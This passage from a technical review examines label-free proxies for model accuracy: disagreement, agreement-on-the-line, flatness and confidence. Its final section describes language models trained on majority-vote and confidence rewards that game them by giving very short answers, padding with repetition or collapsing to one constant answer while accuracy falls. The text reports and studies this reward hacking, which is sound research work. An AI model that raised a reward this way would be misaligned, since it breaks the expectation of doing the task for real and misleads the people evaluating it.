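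If calibration is imperfect, average disagreement and average error differ by at most the ensemble's calibration error, summed over all classes. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this makes the method circular, because measuring calibration error on the target requires labels, which a developer could use to measure the test error directly.

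The developer also cannot assume that calibration on the source data will carry over to the target data. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds downscaled ImageNet photographs of the same classes. On both datasets, calibration worsened as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. Jiang and colleagues added a caveat about the circularity to the final version of their paper.

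This objection undermines the explanation for the link between disagreement and error more than the link itself. In the same experiment, error rose almost linearly with disagreement even as calibration worsened. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting accuracy under distribution shift, found that agreement ranked models better on microscope images of cells (rank correlation 0.979) than on artistic renditions of ImageNet classes (0.926), although calibration was much worse on the cells.

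The theorem still implies that if a search lowers disagreement far below the error, the calibration error must be at least as large as the gap between them. Good calibration among ordinary training runs is therefore no evidence of good calibration among runs selected for agreement.

### What agreement-on-the-line needs from the models

*Agreement-on-the-Line* doesn't assume calibration. It relies on how much agreement changes between source and target, after a transformation $\Phi^{-1}$ (the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution) that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on artificially foggy copies, the two fitted lines were

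$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{target accuracy})=0.834\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{source accuracy})-0.228,$$

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{target agreement})=0.870\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{source agreement})-0.239.$$

For a network with 95% source accuracy, the first line gives a target accuracy of 87.4%. The agreement line gives 88.3%.

When accuracies did not fall on a line, agreements did not either, so developers can check whether agreements fall on a line before relying on that pattern. On tissue images from different hospitals, a straight line explained only 26% of the variation in transformed target accuracy and 23% of the variation in agreement. The paper's more precise estimator had an average error of 5.5 percentage points on these images, compared with 1.5 on the foggy pictures. The check matters because source and target accuracy are sometimes uncorrelated or even negatively correlated, as *Consensus-Driven Active Model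 Selection* (2025) notes.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* recommends selecting the network with the highest source accuracy if the agreements lie on a line. Agreement only determines whether this rule applies, so agreeing more with the other networks doesn't improve a candidate's ranking.

The method's accuracy depends on the set of models used. The more precise estimator needs at least three models, and the two lines matched for neural networks but not for older methods such as random forests. The networks' mistakes must also differ enough on the target. Checkpoints from a single training run differed enough in two tests, where the accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.2 and 3.6 points, but lightly fine-tuned models often did not.

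*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested this by training only a final layer on top of a frozen CLIP network. When each run started from a different random final layer, the accuracy estimates for corrupted CIFAR-10 images had an average relative error of 14.6%. The error was 37.0% when only the order of the training data changed and 35.9% when only the training subset changed. In those two cases, the networks agreed almost as much on the target as on the source, so their agreement line was close to the diagonal, as if the shift did little harm. In the fog example, a diagonal line would predict 95% accuracy for the network that reaches about 87%.

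Test-time adaptation can make the lines more reliable. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, accuracy estimates had an average error of 12.0% for unadapted networks and 2.3% after adaptation with Tent. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, adaptation settings chosen without target labels gave accuracy within one percentage point of the best available.

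This is direct evidence that agreement can guide a search, although the search maximizes an accuracy estimate calculated from the lines rather than agreement itself. The result may also depend on avoiding collapse. For vision transformers, Kim and colleagues used only SAR, an adaptation method that prevents the collapse they report for the other methods on those networks.

### Raising agreement by making the runs alike

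A developer who scores each training recipe by how far two of its runs agree can raise the score without improving either network. Jiang and colleagues measured the size of this effect on CIFAR-10 with different sources of randomness:

| What differs between the two runs | Average test error | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and initial weights | 33.6% | 65.2% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 64.6% |
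| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 69.3% |
| Order of the training data only | 33.5% | 69.8% |

Giving both networks the same training data raised agreement by about four points while the error hardly changed. Fine-tuning both from the same pretrained backbone leaves even less room for them to differ. Two runs with the same data, data order and initial weights would agree completely, whatever their accuracy.

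A search that rewarded agreement would probably favour settings that keep runs close together, such as a very low learning rate or few training steps. This is an inference, because both studies fixed the source of randomness in advance and neither searched for high agreement.

Another approach selects the model that agrees best with a group of classifiers. *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (2026) scores each checkpoint against reference labels based on agreement. For each class, it takes the images with that reference label and computes the share that the checkpoint labels the same way, then averages these shares over the classes. In a ten-class task, a checkpoint that always answers "cat" would score only 10% if every class appears in the reference labels. But if the reference labels contain mistakes that the classifiers share,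 a checkpoint scores higher by repeating them.

Selecting a classifier by its agreement with a group's majority vote is especially likely to pick the wrong one when many members of the group are similar. *Agreement-based Learning* (2018) gives one model alongside nine copies of another as an example of high dependence. If the single model is 90% accurate and the copied one 60%, the majority vote always matches the copied model, so the worse model is selected. Checkpoints from one training run, or samples from one language model, could dominate a vote in the same way.

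*Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) measured true accuracy after using a related score, consistency, to select settings. This score seems to concern one model's predictions, not agreement between two networks. It worked for one adaptation method but failed badly for another. For Tent, the selected settings gave 47.1% average accuracy, close to the 48.3% from oracle selection. For AdaContrast, they gave 20.7%, compared with 51.2% from oracle selection.

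*AETTA* (2024) estimates the accuracy of an adapting network by comparing its predictions with those of copies in which some units are randomly switched off. It also uses the entropy of the network's average prediction over a batch. The entropy can help expose collapse, because a network that gives every picture the same confident answer agrees with its copies but has almost no entropy in its average prediction. When the networks adapted to one type of image damage at a time, the average estimation error ranged from 3.9 to 20.2 percentage points, depending on the dataset and adaptation method.

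### Training two networks to agree

Training can increase agreement by changing one network's correct answer to match another's mistake. Suppose a picture shows a dog. Network $f$ gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, while $g$ gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The cat logit minus the dog logit is 2.20 for $f$ and $-0.41$ for $g$. If training minimizes the squared gap between these differences and moves both by the same amount, both end at 0.90, and each network gives "cat" a probability of 0.71. The networks now agree on this picture because $g$ has switched from the right answer to the wrong one.

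The more confident network prevails in this example, so the same procedure helps if confident answers are usually right. *Agreement-based Learning* reports that training several models together while encouraging them to agree performed significantly better than alternative methods, and that adding unlabelled data improved performance further. Agreement can therefore be a useful training objective, at least alongside labelled examples.

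There is less evidence that agreement training itself causes harm. MCD, a method in the benchmark by Musgrave and colleagues, alternates between training two classifiers to disagree on target images and training their shared features to make them agree. Its failure on the webcam-to-Amazon task is not clear evidence against agreement training, because MCD combines several objectives and the accuracy figures do not show whether the failed models agreed more.

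Co-training theory, which Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell introduced in 1998, gives conditions under which agreement is informative. Each input has two views, such as the words on a web page and the words in links to it. Each view must be enough on its own to determine the label, and once the label is known, one view must give no further information about the other. Two classifiers that each use a different view then make independent mistakes within each class.

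Suppose, in addition, that the classifiers have accuracies $a$ and $b$ in every class and spread their mistakes evenly over the $K-1$ wrong answers. Then

$$\text{agreement}=ab+\frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{K-1}.$$

As long as both accuracies exceed $1/K$ (only 10% with ten classes), agreement can rise only if at least one classifier becomes more accurate. This result requires the assumption that each classifier is equally accurate in every class, because two constant classifiers also satisfy the independence condition.

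Two networks that receive the same pixels have no such separation between views. *Agreement-on-the-Line* describes earlier methods that estimate accuracy without labels by assuming independent errors and better-than-random classifiers. For two classes and three classifiers with pairwise agreements $g_{12}$, $g_{13}$ and $g_{23}$, under the same even-accuracy assumption, the first classifier's accuracy $a_1$ satisfies

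$$(2a_1-1)^2=\frac{(2g_{12}-1)(2g_{13}-1)}{2g_{23}-1}.$$

When three independent classifiers are each 80% accurate, each pair agrees on 68% of pictures, and the formula correctly estimates their accuracy as 80%. If shared mistakes raise each pair's agreement to 90%, the estimate rises to 94.7%, although each classifier is still 80% accurate.

### Searching for a classifier that disagrees

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use disagreement to estimate how badly a network might fail. They train a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with network $h$ on the source but disagree with it as much as possible on the target. The critic $h'$ represents an alternative labelling of the target, and its disagreement discrepancy is

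$$\Delta(h,h')=\text{disagreement}_{\text{target}}(h,h')-\text{disagreement}_{\text{source}}(h,h').$$

If $h'$ were the true labelling $y^*$, disagreement would be error, so target error equals source error plus $\Delta(h,y^*)$. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the true one, $\Delta(h,y^*)\le\Delta(h,h')$. With $n_s$ source and $n_t$ target pictures held out from the critic's training, and hats marking values measured on them, the following bound then holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

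$$\text{target error}\le\widehat{\text{source error}}+\hat\Delta(h,h')+\sqrt{\frac{(n_s+4n_t)\log(1/\delta)}{2n_sn_t}}.$$

For example, suppose a network has 8% source error, and its critic disagrees with it on 25% of target pictures and 3% of source pictures. With 10,000 pictures from each domain and $\delta=0.01$, the sampling term is 3.4 points. If the assumption holds, the target error is at most $8+22+3.4=33.4\%$.

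Developers cannot verify that assumption without labels either. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, it is equivalent to the bound itself. The reason to accept the assumption is that the true labelling is unlikely to be worse for the network than the worst simple alternative. They therefore restrict the critic to linear functions of the network's features or logits.

Optimization pressure has the opposite effect here. A more thorough search for a critic raises the estimated error, so the main danger is searching too little. The bound can even detect the failure of a network that is perfect on the source but always answers "cat" on the target. If the ten classes are equally common, a critic that changes "cat" to "dog" and copies every other answer disagrees with the network on all target pictures but only a tenth of source pictures. Before the sampling term, the bound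 is then 90%, which is the true error.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image datasets, with $\delta=0.01$. They reported separately on networks trained with domain-adversarial methods such as DANN and CDAN:

| Method | Bound held, other training | Average gap from true error | Bound held, adversarial training | Average gap from true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on features | 100% | 28.1 points | 100% | 19.2 points |
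| Critic on logits | 98.9% | 15.0 points | 75.0% | 9.4 points |
| Confidence threshold of Garg and colleagues | 30.0% | 6.7 points | 18.3% | 8.4 points |

(The confidence threshold gives an estimate and not a bound, so its row shows how often the estimated error was at least the true error.)

The more reliable bound is also looser. Its average gap of 28 points may be too wide to help a developer choose between two reasonable networks, but it could still rule out a very poor one.

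Rosenfeld and Garg predicted the weaker result for domain-adversarial networks from how those methods work. Adversarial training makes source and target features hard to tell apart. But a critic with a large discrepancy $\Delta$ can be used to tell them apart, by guessing "target" wherever the critic and network disagree and "source" elsewhere. With equal numbers of pictures from each domain, this guess is correct with probability $(1+\Delta)/2$. If training prevents any such guess from being right more than 60% of the time, no critic can have a discrepancy above 0.2, however large the true error is.

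This is a measured example of training that suppresses a warning signal even though nobody trained the networks to lower the bound itself. Other differences between the two groups may explain part of the drop in reliability, since the confidence threshold also overestimated accuracy more often for the adversarially trained networks. When the logit-based bound overestimated those networks' accuracy, it did so by 5.3 points on average, compared with 10.0 points when the confidence threshold did.

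## Flatness as a target

Unlike confidence and agreement, which depend only on a network's outputs, flatness also depends on its weights. A developer can therefore change flatness without changing any predictions, which should make it easy to game. Even so, training methods that optimize for flatness often raise accuracy.

### Sharpness and the data behind it

Sharpness is the opposite of flatness. For weights $\theta$ and a loss $L$, it is the largest rise in the loss within a small ball of radius $\rho$ around those weights:

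$$S_\rho(\theta)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta).$$

This worst-case version looks for the most damaging direction, unlike the earlier average-case version, which uses random directions.

Most studies compute $L$ on labelled source data. The resulting sharpness needs no target labels, so it can serve as a label-free proxy for target accuracy, but it contains no information about the target. Computing sharpness on unlabelled target pictures gives a different proxy and requires a loss that works without labels, such as prediction entropy. The earlier network, which is right on every source picture but answers "cat" to every webcam picture, would look flat on the target however sharp its loss is on the source.

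### Equal predictions with unequal sharpness

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) showed that sharpness can change while a network's predictions stay the same. In the two-layer network $f(x)=\theta_2\,\mathrm{relu}(\theta_1x)$, relu replaces negative numbers with zero, so $\mathrm{relu}(az)=a\,\mathrm{relu}(z)$ for any positive $a$. Multiplying $\theta_1$ by $a$ and dividing $\theta_2$ by $a$ therefore leaves every output unchanged.

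The smallest example has one weight per layer, one input $x=1$ and a correct output of 1. With squared error and positive weights, the loss is $(\theta_1\theta_2-1)^2$. The weights $(1,1)$ and $(0.1,10)$ both give a loss of zero and agree on every other input:

| Weights | Sharpness, $\rho=0.1$ | Largest curvature | Scale-adjusted sharpness, $\rho=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,\,1)$ | 0.021 | 4 | 0.021 |
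| $(0.1,\,10)$ | 1.00 | 200 | 0.021 |

In the second network, a step of 0.1 reduces the first weight to zero, which makes the output zero and the loss 1. The general proof uses the same idea. It shrinks the first layer until its length equals $\rho$, so a step of length $\rho$ can set that layer to zero, and the ball therefore contains a network that gives the same output for every input. Dinh and colleagues also prove that for any minimum with non-zero curvature, there is an equally accurate minimum with arbitrarily large curvature.

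A search for flat models would exploit rescaling in the other direction. This does not help in the example, because the curvature is $2(\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2)$ and cannot fall below 4 while the product of the weights is 1. But in many networks, the overall size of some weights has no effect because a normalization step follows them. Doubling those weights does not change the predictions but divides the curvature along them by four. For one such design, weight normalization, Dinh and colleagues conclude that every minimum has an equally accurate counterpart that is arbitrarily flat in those weights. A search could therefore keep improving this flatness score without changing the classifier's predictions.

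### What scale adjustment repairs

Adaptive sharpness limits the change to each weight in proportion to that weight's size:

$$S^{\text{adapt}}_\rho(\theta)=\max_{\|\delta/|\theta|\|\le\rho}L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta),$$

with the division taken weight by weight. In the example, both networks can now change their weights by the same percentages, so both have a sharpness of 0.021. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, show that this also deals with the main rescalings in residual networks and vision transformers, two common types of image network.

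Flatness measures based on relative weight changes still depend on a classifier's confidence. If a linear classifier with two classes favors the correct one by a logit margin of 2, shrinking its weights by 10% cuts the margin to 1.8 and raises the cross-entropy loss by 0.026. If the margin is 20, the same relative change raises the loss by only about 0.00000001. Larger logits therefore make a classifier look flatter without changing its answers, much as they lower prediction entropy. A further correction for this divides each image's logits by their standard deviation across the classes before computing the loss.

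### Whether flatter models are more accurate

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on several collections of trained models, always computing it on the labelled training data. They distinguish a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates highly with test error, from a weak one, that the flattest models are accurate even if some sharp models are too. Selecting a model by its flatness requires only the weak hypothesis to be true.

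They used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares models in pairs. A correlation of 1 means that the flatter model of every pair has the lower error, and −1 that it always has the higher error. The table gives worst-case adaptive sharpness at one perturbation size per collection:

| Models | Logits | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Normalized | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.09 |
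| The same | Raw | −0.42 | −0.41 to −0.27 |
| 72 CLIP models, all but one fine-tuned on ImageNet | Normalized | 0.04 | −0.41 to −0.28 |
| The same | Raw | 0.20 | −0.58 to −0.18 |
| 50 BERT language models | Normalized | 0.04 | −0.21 to −0.09 |
| The same | Raw | 0.04 | −0.24 to −0.07 |
| Residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 | Normalized | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| The same | Raw | −0.36 | −0.42 |
| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | Normalized | −0.20 | −0.23 |
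| The same | Raw | −0.68 | −0.63 |

(For the ImageNet models, the shifted data are artistic renditions, sketches and photographs chosen because networks misclassify them. For BERT, they are three sets of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail. For CIFAR-10, they are artificially damaged pictures.)

The correlation of −0.58 means that the flatter of two CLIP models had the higher error in about 79% of pairs. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that none of the collections supports either hypothesis.

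Some variants, such as average-case sharpness with normalized logits, did better. Among the 56 transformers, this measure had a correlation of 0.42 to 0.46 with error on ImageNet and 0.29 to 0.43 with error on the three shifted datasets. But for similar transformers first trained on a larger collection of images, its correlation with ImageNet error was between −0.25 and −0.11. A developer would have needed labels to learn which group of transformers the measure worked for.

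The learning rate explains part of this pattern. Higher learning rates tend to produce flatter models. These rates can help a residual network trained from scratch, but in fine-tuning they can damage features that CLIP learned from a far larger dataset. Picking the flattest CLIP model would therefore tend to favour high learning rates and reduce robustness. The learning rate does not explain the correlation of −0.58 that one average-case measure had on one set of sentence pairs for the BERT models, because those models differed only in their random seeds.

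Among the CIFAR-10 residual networks, sharpness tracked error well within groups that shared data augmentation (random alterations to the training pictures), but not across groups. Flatness might therefore help tune a learning rate when everything else stays fixed, but mislead in a search that also varies augmentation. Soft neighborhood density showed a similar difference between narrow and wide searches.

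Andriushchenko and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that any single measure of sharpness can work everywhere. In a simple regression model, one suitably scaled average-case sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, while the worst-case version equals the largest absolute coefficient. A small sum is a good sign when only a few inputs matter, and a small maximum is a good sign when many inputs matter about equally. The better measure therefore depends on the true relationship between inputs and output, which the developer is trying to learn.

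Earlier evidence was more favourable. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) reports a high correlation between sharpness and test accuracy in its experiments. It also cites a comparison of more than 40 measures by Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, in which sharpness measures were the best predictors. That comparison used small image datasets and older convolutional networks, and critics objected that its protocol could hide cases where a measure fails.

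Researchers are still looking for better definitions of flatness. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes one that, according to its full title, strongly correlates with generalization (accuracy on new data). The positive results for the 2026 flatness measure for convolutional networks come from data similar to the training data, so they do not address the negative correlations under distribution shift.

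### Training for flatness

If optimizing sharpness simply destroyed its link with accuracy, training against it should not help. But it often does. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced a method known as SAM that minimizes the highest loss in the ball:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}L(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\|\theta\|^2 .$$

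The first term equals the ordinary loss plus the sharpness, and the second discourages large weights. Finding the exact maximum would be too slow, so each training step approximates it:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss on a batch of labelled pictures.
2. Move the weights uphill by $\hat\delta=\rho\,g/\|g\|$.
3. Compute the gradient again at $\theta+\hat\delta$.
4. Return to $\theta$ and take an ordinary training step with the second gradient.

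SAM needs two gradient computations per step, so Foret and colleagues let the ordinary runs train for up to twice as many passes through the data. Even so, SAM cut a standard wide residual network's test error from 3.5% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.8% to 16.5% on CIFAR-100. With longer training and stronger augmentation, SAM cut the error from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.1% to 12.8% on CIFAR-100.

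These gains count against a simple version of Goodhart's law in which any proxy becomes useless once somebody optimizes it. But SAM optimizes fit to the correct labels as well as flatness, so its loss penalizes a constant classifier for its mistakes. Foret and colleagues also chose $\rho$, which sets how hard SAM pushes for flatness, from six values by accuracy on labelled pictures held out from the training data.

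### Equally flat models that differ in accuracy

SAM's success does not show that flatness itself causes the gain. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) examines this in networks small enough for proofs. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. The paper measures sharpness as the sum of the loss's curvatures in all weight directions, and compares only models that fit the training data perfectly.

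| Two-layer relu network | Do all the flattest models generalize? | Does SAM find one that does? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | Yes | Yes |
| With bias | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalization | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

(A bias is an adjustable constant added before the relu. The second column reports proofs, which for batch normalization assume a special training set, and the third reports experiments.)

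The bias matters because it lets the network memorize. For a training input $x_i$, the unit $\mathrm{relu}(x_i\cdot x-(d-1))$ outputs 1 when $x=x_i$ and 0 for every other possible input. A network with one such unit per training example can store every label without learning anything about the rule. Wen and colleagues prove that such a network can be as flat as any model that fits the data and still fail on every unseen input. They also prove that another network with a bias is equally flat and makes no errors.

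A flatness score cannot distinguish between two equally flat models when only one of them generalizes. With layer normalization, some of the flattest models fail to generalize, yet SAM reached one that does. Something about the path training takes must therefore matter besides the final sharpness, but Wen and colleagues leave open what it is. Their networks and data are much simpler than those used in practice.

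### Weight averaging under domain shift

SWAD, a 2021 method by Cha and colleagues, seeks flat minima for domain generalization, where developers train on labelled source domains and have no target data. It averages the weights from many steps of one training run because the average should lie in a flatter region than the individual models.

Andriushchenko and colleagues cite SWAD for the common expectation that flatter models are more robust to distribution shifts. Their results, especially for CLIP, are evidence that this does not hold in general. They did not evaluate SWAD itself, so its weight averaging may still help. But even if it improved accuracy, flatness might not be the reason, because averaging may also cancel noise from individual training steps.

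### Flatness of the entropy loss

SAR, a test-time adaptation method, uses SAM without the labels that normally constrain it. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) designed it to prevent the collapse that entropy minimization can cause, and described it in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*. They observed that the size of the gradient jumped as a network began to collapse and then fell almost to zero. They reasoned that a few large, misleading gradients would do less damage in a flat region.

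SAR adds three components to entropy minimization. It skips images whose prediction entropy exceeds about 2.76, which is 40% of the maximum for 1,000 classes. It applies the SAM procedure to the entropy loss on the remaining images, with $\rho=0.05$. It also restores the original weights if a running average of the entropy falls below 0.2, because collapsed networks have very low prediction entropy.

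Niu and colleagues added the components one at a time on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with pictures arriving in class order. They used a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both with normalization layers that do not depend on the batch. The first two columns of accuracies are averages over 15 kinds of damage:

| Method | ResNet-50 | Transformer | Transformer, shot noise | Transformer, snow | Transformer, frost |
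|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 30.6% | 29.9% | 6.7% | 15.8% | 26.3% |
| Entropy minimization | 24.6% | 47.6% | 1.9% | 10.1% | 14.7% |
| With filter | 31.7% | 53.1% | 35.7% | 13.3% | 21.4% |
| With filter and flatness | 37.0% | 54.5% | 47.6% | 19.7% | 22.1% |
| With filter, flatness and reset | 37.0% | 58.2% | 47.6% | 49.1% | 48.3% |

Seeking flatness raised the ResNet's average accuracy by 5.3 points. Fog alone accounted for 3.1 of those points, with accuracy on it rising from 2.4% to 49.3%. For the transformer, seeking flatness added only 1.4 points, compared with 5.5 from the filter and 3.7 from the reset. On snow and frost, seeking flatness barely helped, and only the reset produced a large recovery.

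The size of the benefit also depended on how the pictures arrived. When the networks adapted to one picture at a time, flatness raised the transformer's average from 50.5% to 55.7% and the ResNet's from 32.8% to 34.4%. When all 15 kinds of damage were mixed, it added 2.0 points for the transformer and 0.1 for the ResNet. (The paper labels both sets of mixed results as ResNet, but the second matches its transformer results elsewhere.)

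These ablations do not isolate the effect of flatness, because Niu and colleagues always added it after the filter. Even the full method sometimes did harm. Adaptation lowered the ResNet's accuracy from 40.4% to 22.5% on snow and from 18.7% to 9.2% on elastic distortion.

They also varied $\rho$ for the transformer on shot noise. Accuracy was 40.3% at 0.01 and between 47.2% and 47.7% from 0.03 to 0.1. Pushing harder for flatness did not cause overoptimization within this range, though larger values of $\rho$ might.

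### Why a useful training term can be a poor validator

SAM and SAR change how a network trains, but neither uses a sharpness score to choose between finished models. If developers tuned SAM's radius $\rho$ by measured sharpness instead of held-out accuracy, they would probably keep choosing larger values even after accuracy began to fall, because a larger radius penalizes sharpness over a wider region.

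When the flatness score is computed on unlabelled target data, a confidently collapsed network looks very flat. Training for flatness may help a network avoid collapse, but selecting by entropy sharpness would favour a collapsed network if one is among the candidates.

Selecting models by flatness is more plausible when the candidates are similar and all still work. Yu and colleagues' output flatness score, computed on target images, correlated moderately with detection accuracy. Andriushchenko and colleagues' negative results do not contradict this, because they concern flatness on source data. But a moderate correlation would not prevent a wider search from selecting flat models that fail.

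## Language models rewarded for their own majority vote or confidence

Tent and SAR train image classifiers to be more confident in their own predictions. Developers of language models do something similar when they have problems but no answer key. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from probabilities it computes. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a rule assigns each a reward, and training makes high-reward solutions more likely. For mathematics problems, the reward is usually 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. A majority-vote reward replaces the key with the model's most common answer across its solutions.

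### One update with a majority-vote reward

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this reward in *TTRL* (short for test-time reinforcement learning), which trains a model on unlabelled test problems. An update has five steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution.
3. The commonest answer becomes the label.
4. Each solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.
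5. Training adjusts the weights to make the rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose five of eight solutions give the answer 12 and three give 15. The five majority solutions each get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0, so the average reward is 0.625. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Each solution ending in 12 then has a weight of 0.77 in the update, and each one ending in 15 has a weight of −1.29. If all eight solutions agree, every weight is zero and the problem has no effect on the update.

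The method needs answers that a program can compare, so it suits mathematics better than essays. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026), TTRL raised the accuracy of the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 66.4% to 85.2% on the 500 problems of MATH-500, with each answer chosen by majority vote among 64 solutions.

### How a 60% answer drives out a 40% answer

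Now suppose that 15 is the right answer, and the model gives it 40% of the time and 12 the other 60%. A large enough vote almost always picks 12. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what the reward then does to the model. They assume a standard form of training that maximizes the reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model, which limits how far the model moves. If the current model is the reference and training reaches the optimum, the probability $p$ of the winning answer becomes

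$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the winning answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, chosen here for illustration, the model changes as follows:

| Round | Average majority-vote reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 40.0% |
| 1 | 0.803 | 19.7% |
| 2 | 0.917 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 0.968 | 3.2% |
| 4 | 0.988 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.4% |

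The reward approaches its maximum as accuracy approaches zero. He and colleagues prove that, if the same answer keeps winning the vote, the model ends up giving only that answer. Training does not change the relative probabilities of the solutions that lead to that answer, so it does not favour better reasoning.

Training is less predictable when each vote uses fewer solutions. With only three, the right answer, 15, wins 35% of the time at the start, and each win pushes the model back towards it. A lucky run could therefore end on 15, although the average push is towards 12.

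The same process helps on problems where the right answer is the model's most common one. Suppose the model answers correctly 60% of the time on 70% of the problems, and 40% of the time on the rest, where a wrong answer is more common. Its average accuracy is 54%. If the model converges to its most common answer on every problem, accuracy rises to 70%, but it now always fails on the other 30%. A gain in average accuracy can therefore hide problems where the right answer has become much harder to recover.

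### Rewards for confidence

Other methods reward the model for being sure of what it writes. For a solution of $T$ tokens, let $\pi_t$ be the model's probabilities for the token in position $t$, $\pi_t(y_t)$ the probability of the token it actually wrote, $H$ the entropy and $U$ the uniform distribution over all possible tokens. He and colleagues tested four such rewards:

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
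| Token-level entropy | $-\frac1T\sum_t H(\pi_t)$ |
| Trajectory-level entropy | $\frac1T\sum_t\log\pi_t(y_t)$ |
| Probability | $\prod_t\pi_t(y_t)$ |
| Self-certainty | $\frac1T\sum_t\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,\pi_t)$ |

The first is the negative of the entropy that Tent minimizes, averaged over tokens instead of images. Self-certainty is high when the model's probabilities are far from uniform.

Unlike a classifier, a language model can also raise the proxy by changing the length of its output. If every token has a probability of 0.99, the probability reward is 0.37 for a solution of 100 tokens and 0.90 for one of 10 tokens, so shorter solutions get a higher reward regardless of whether they are correct. With the entropy reward, the model can gain by writing more. A 100-token solution with an average entropy of 0.5 gets a reward of −0.5. Adding 100 tokens of predictable repetition with almost no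 entropy raises the reward to about −0.25 without changing the answer.

### Gains followed by collapse

Both tricks appeared in experiments by He and colleagues, who include *TTRL*'s first author. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with 1.7 billion weights that has not been tuned to follow instructions, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. They measured accuracy on three mathematics competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023), averaged over 32 solutions to each problem.

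At first, training on the majority vote matched or beat training on the answer key in all three competitions. Later, training overoptimized the majority-vote reward, which kept rising while accuracy fell. This reward also agreed less and less with the reward the answer key would have given.

To test whether poor settings caused the collapse, He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty for moving away from the reference model and the number of solutions per problem. The model eventually got worse under nearly all settings. Even when they combined the most stable ones, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. They conclude that collapse is a basic limit of every reward computed from the model's own outputs, but they tested only five rewards on mathematics, which is too little to establish such a broad claim.

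The five rewards failed in different ways:

| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| Majority vote and self-certainty | Slow decline, with no collapse in the first pass through the data |
| Probability | Very short, confident answers |
| Token-level and trajectory-level entropy | Repetitive text |

He and colleagues suggest that averaging the log-probability over the length of the solution would probably reduce the bias towards short answers. But that average is their trajectory-level entropy reward, which led to repetition, so the correction would replace the bias towards short answers with one towards repetition.

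Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had already found in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that majority-vote training could fail. According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026), the model in their most extreme case gave the same answer to every problem. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this failure with the answer "0". A model that always answers "0" is like the classifier that always answers "cat". The model earns the full majority-vote reward on every problem, but it is right only when the correct answer is zero.

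Once a model has reached this state, GRPO cannot move it out. All the solutions to a problem earn the same reward, so each solution's weight in the update is zero. The same thing happens to a model that always gives the right answer, so the reward cannot be used to distinguish the two models.

Zhang and colleagues propose a reward that also depends on the intermediate steps of a solution. It favours solutions whose steps consistently make their own final answer more likely than rival answers. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this reward gave 51.2% accuracy on mathematics, compared with 51.8% for training on the answer key. The result shows that the reward can produce gains, but not whether they survive longer training. He and colleagues did not include this reward in their collapse tests.

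### Small and large training sets

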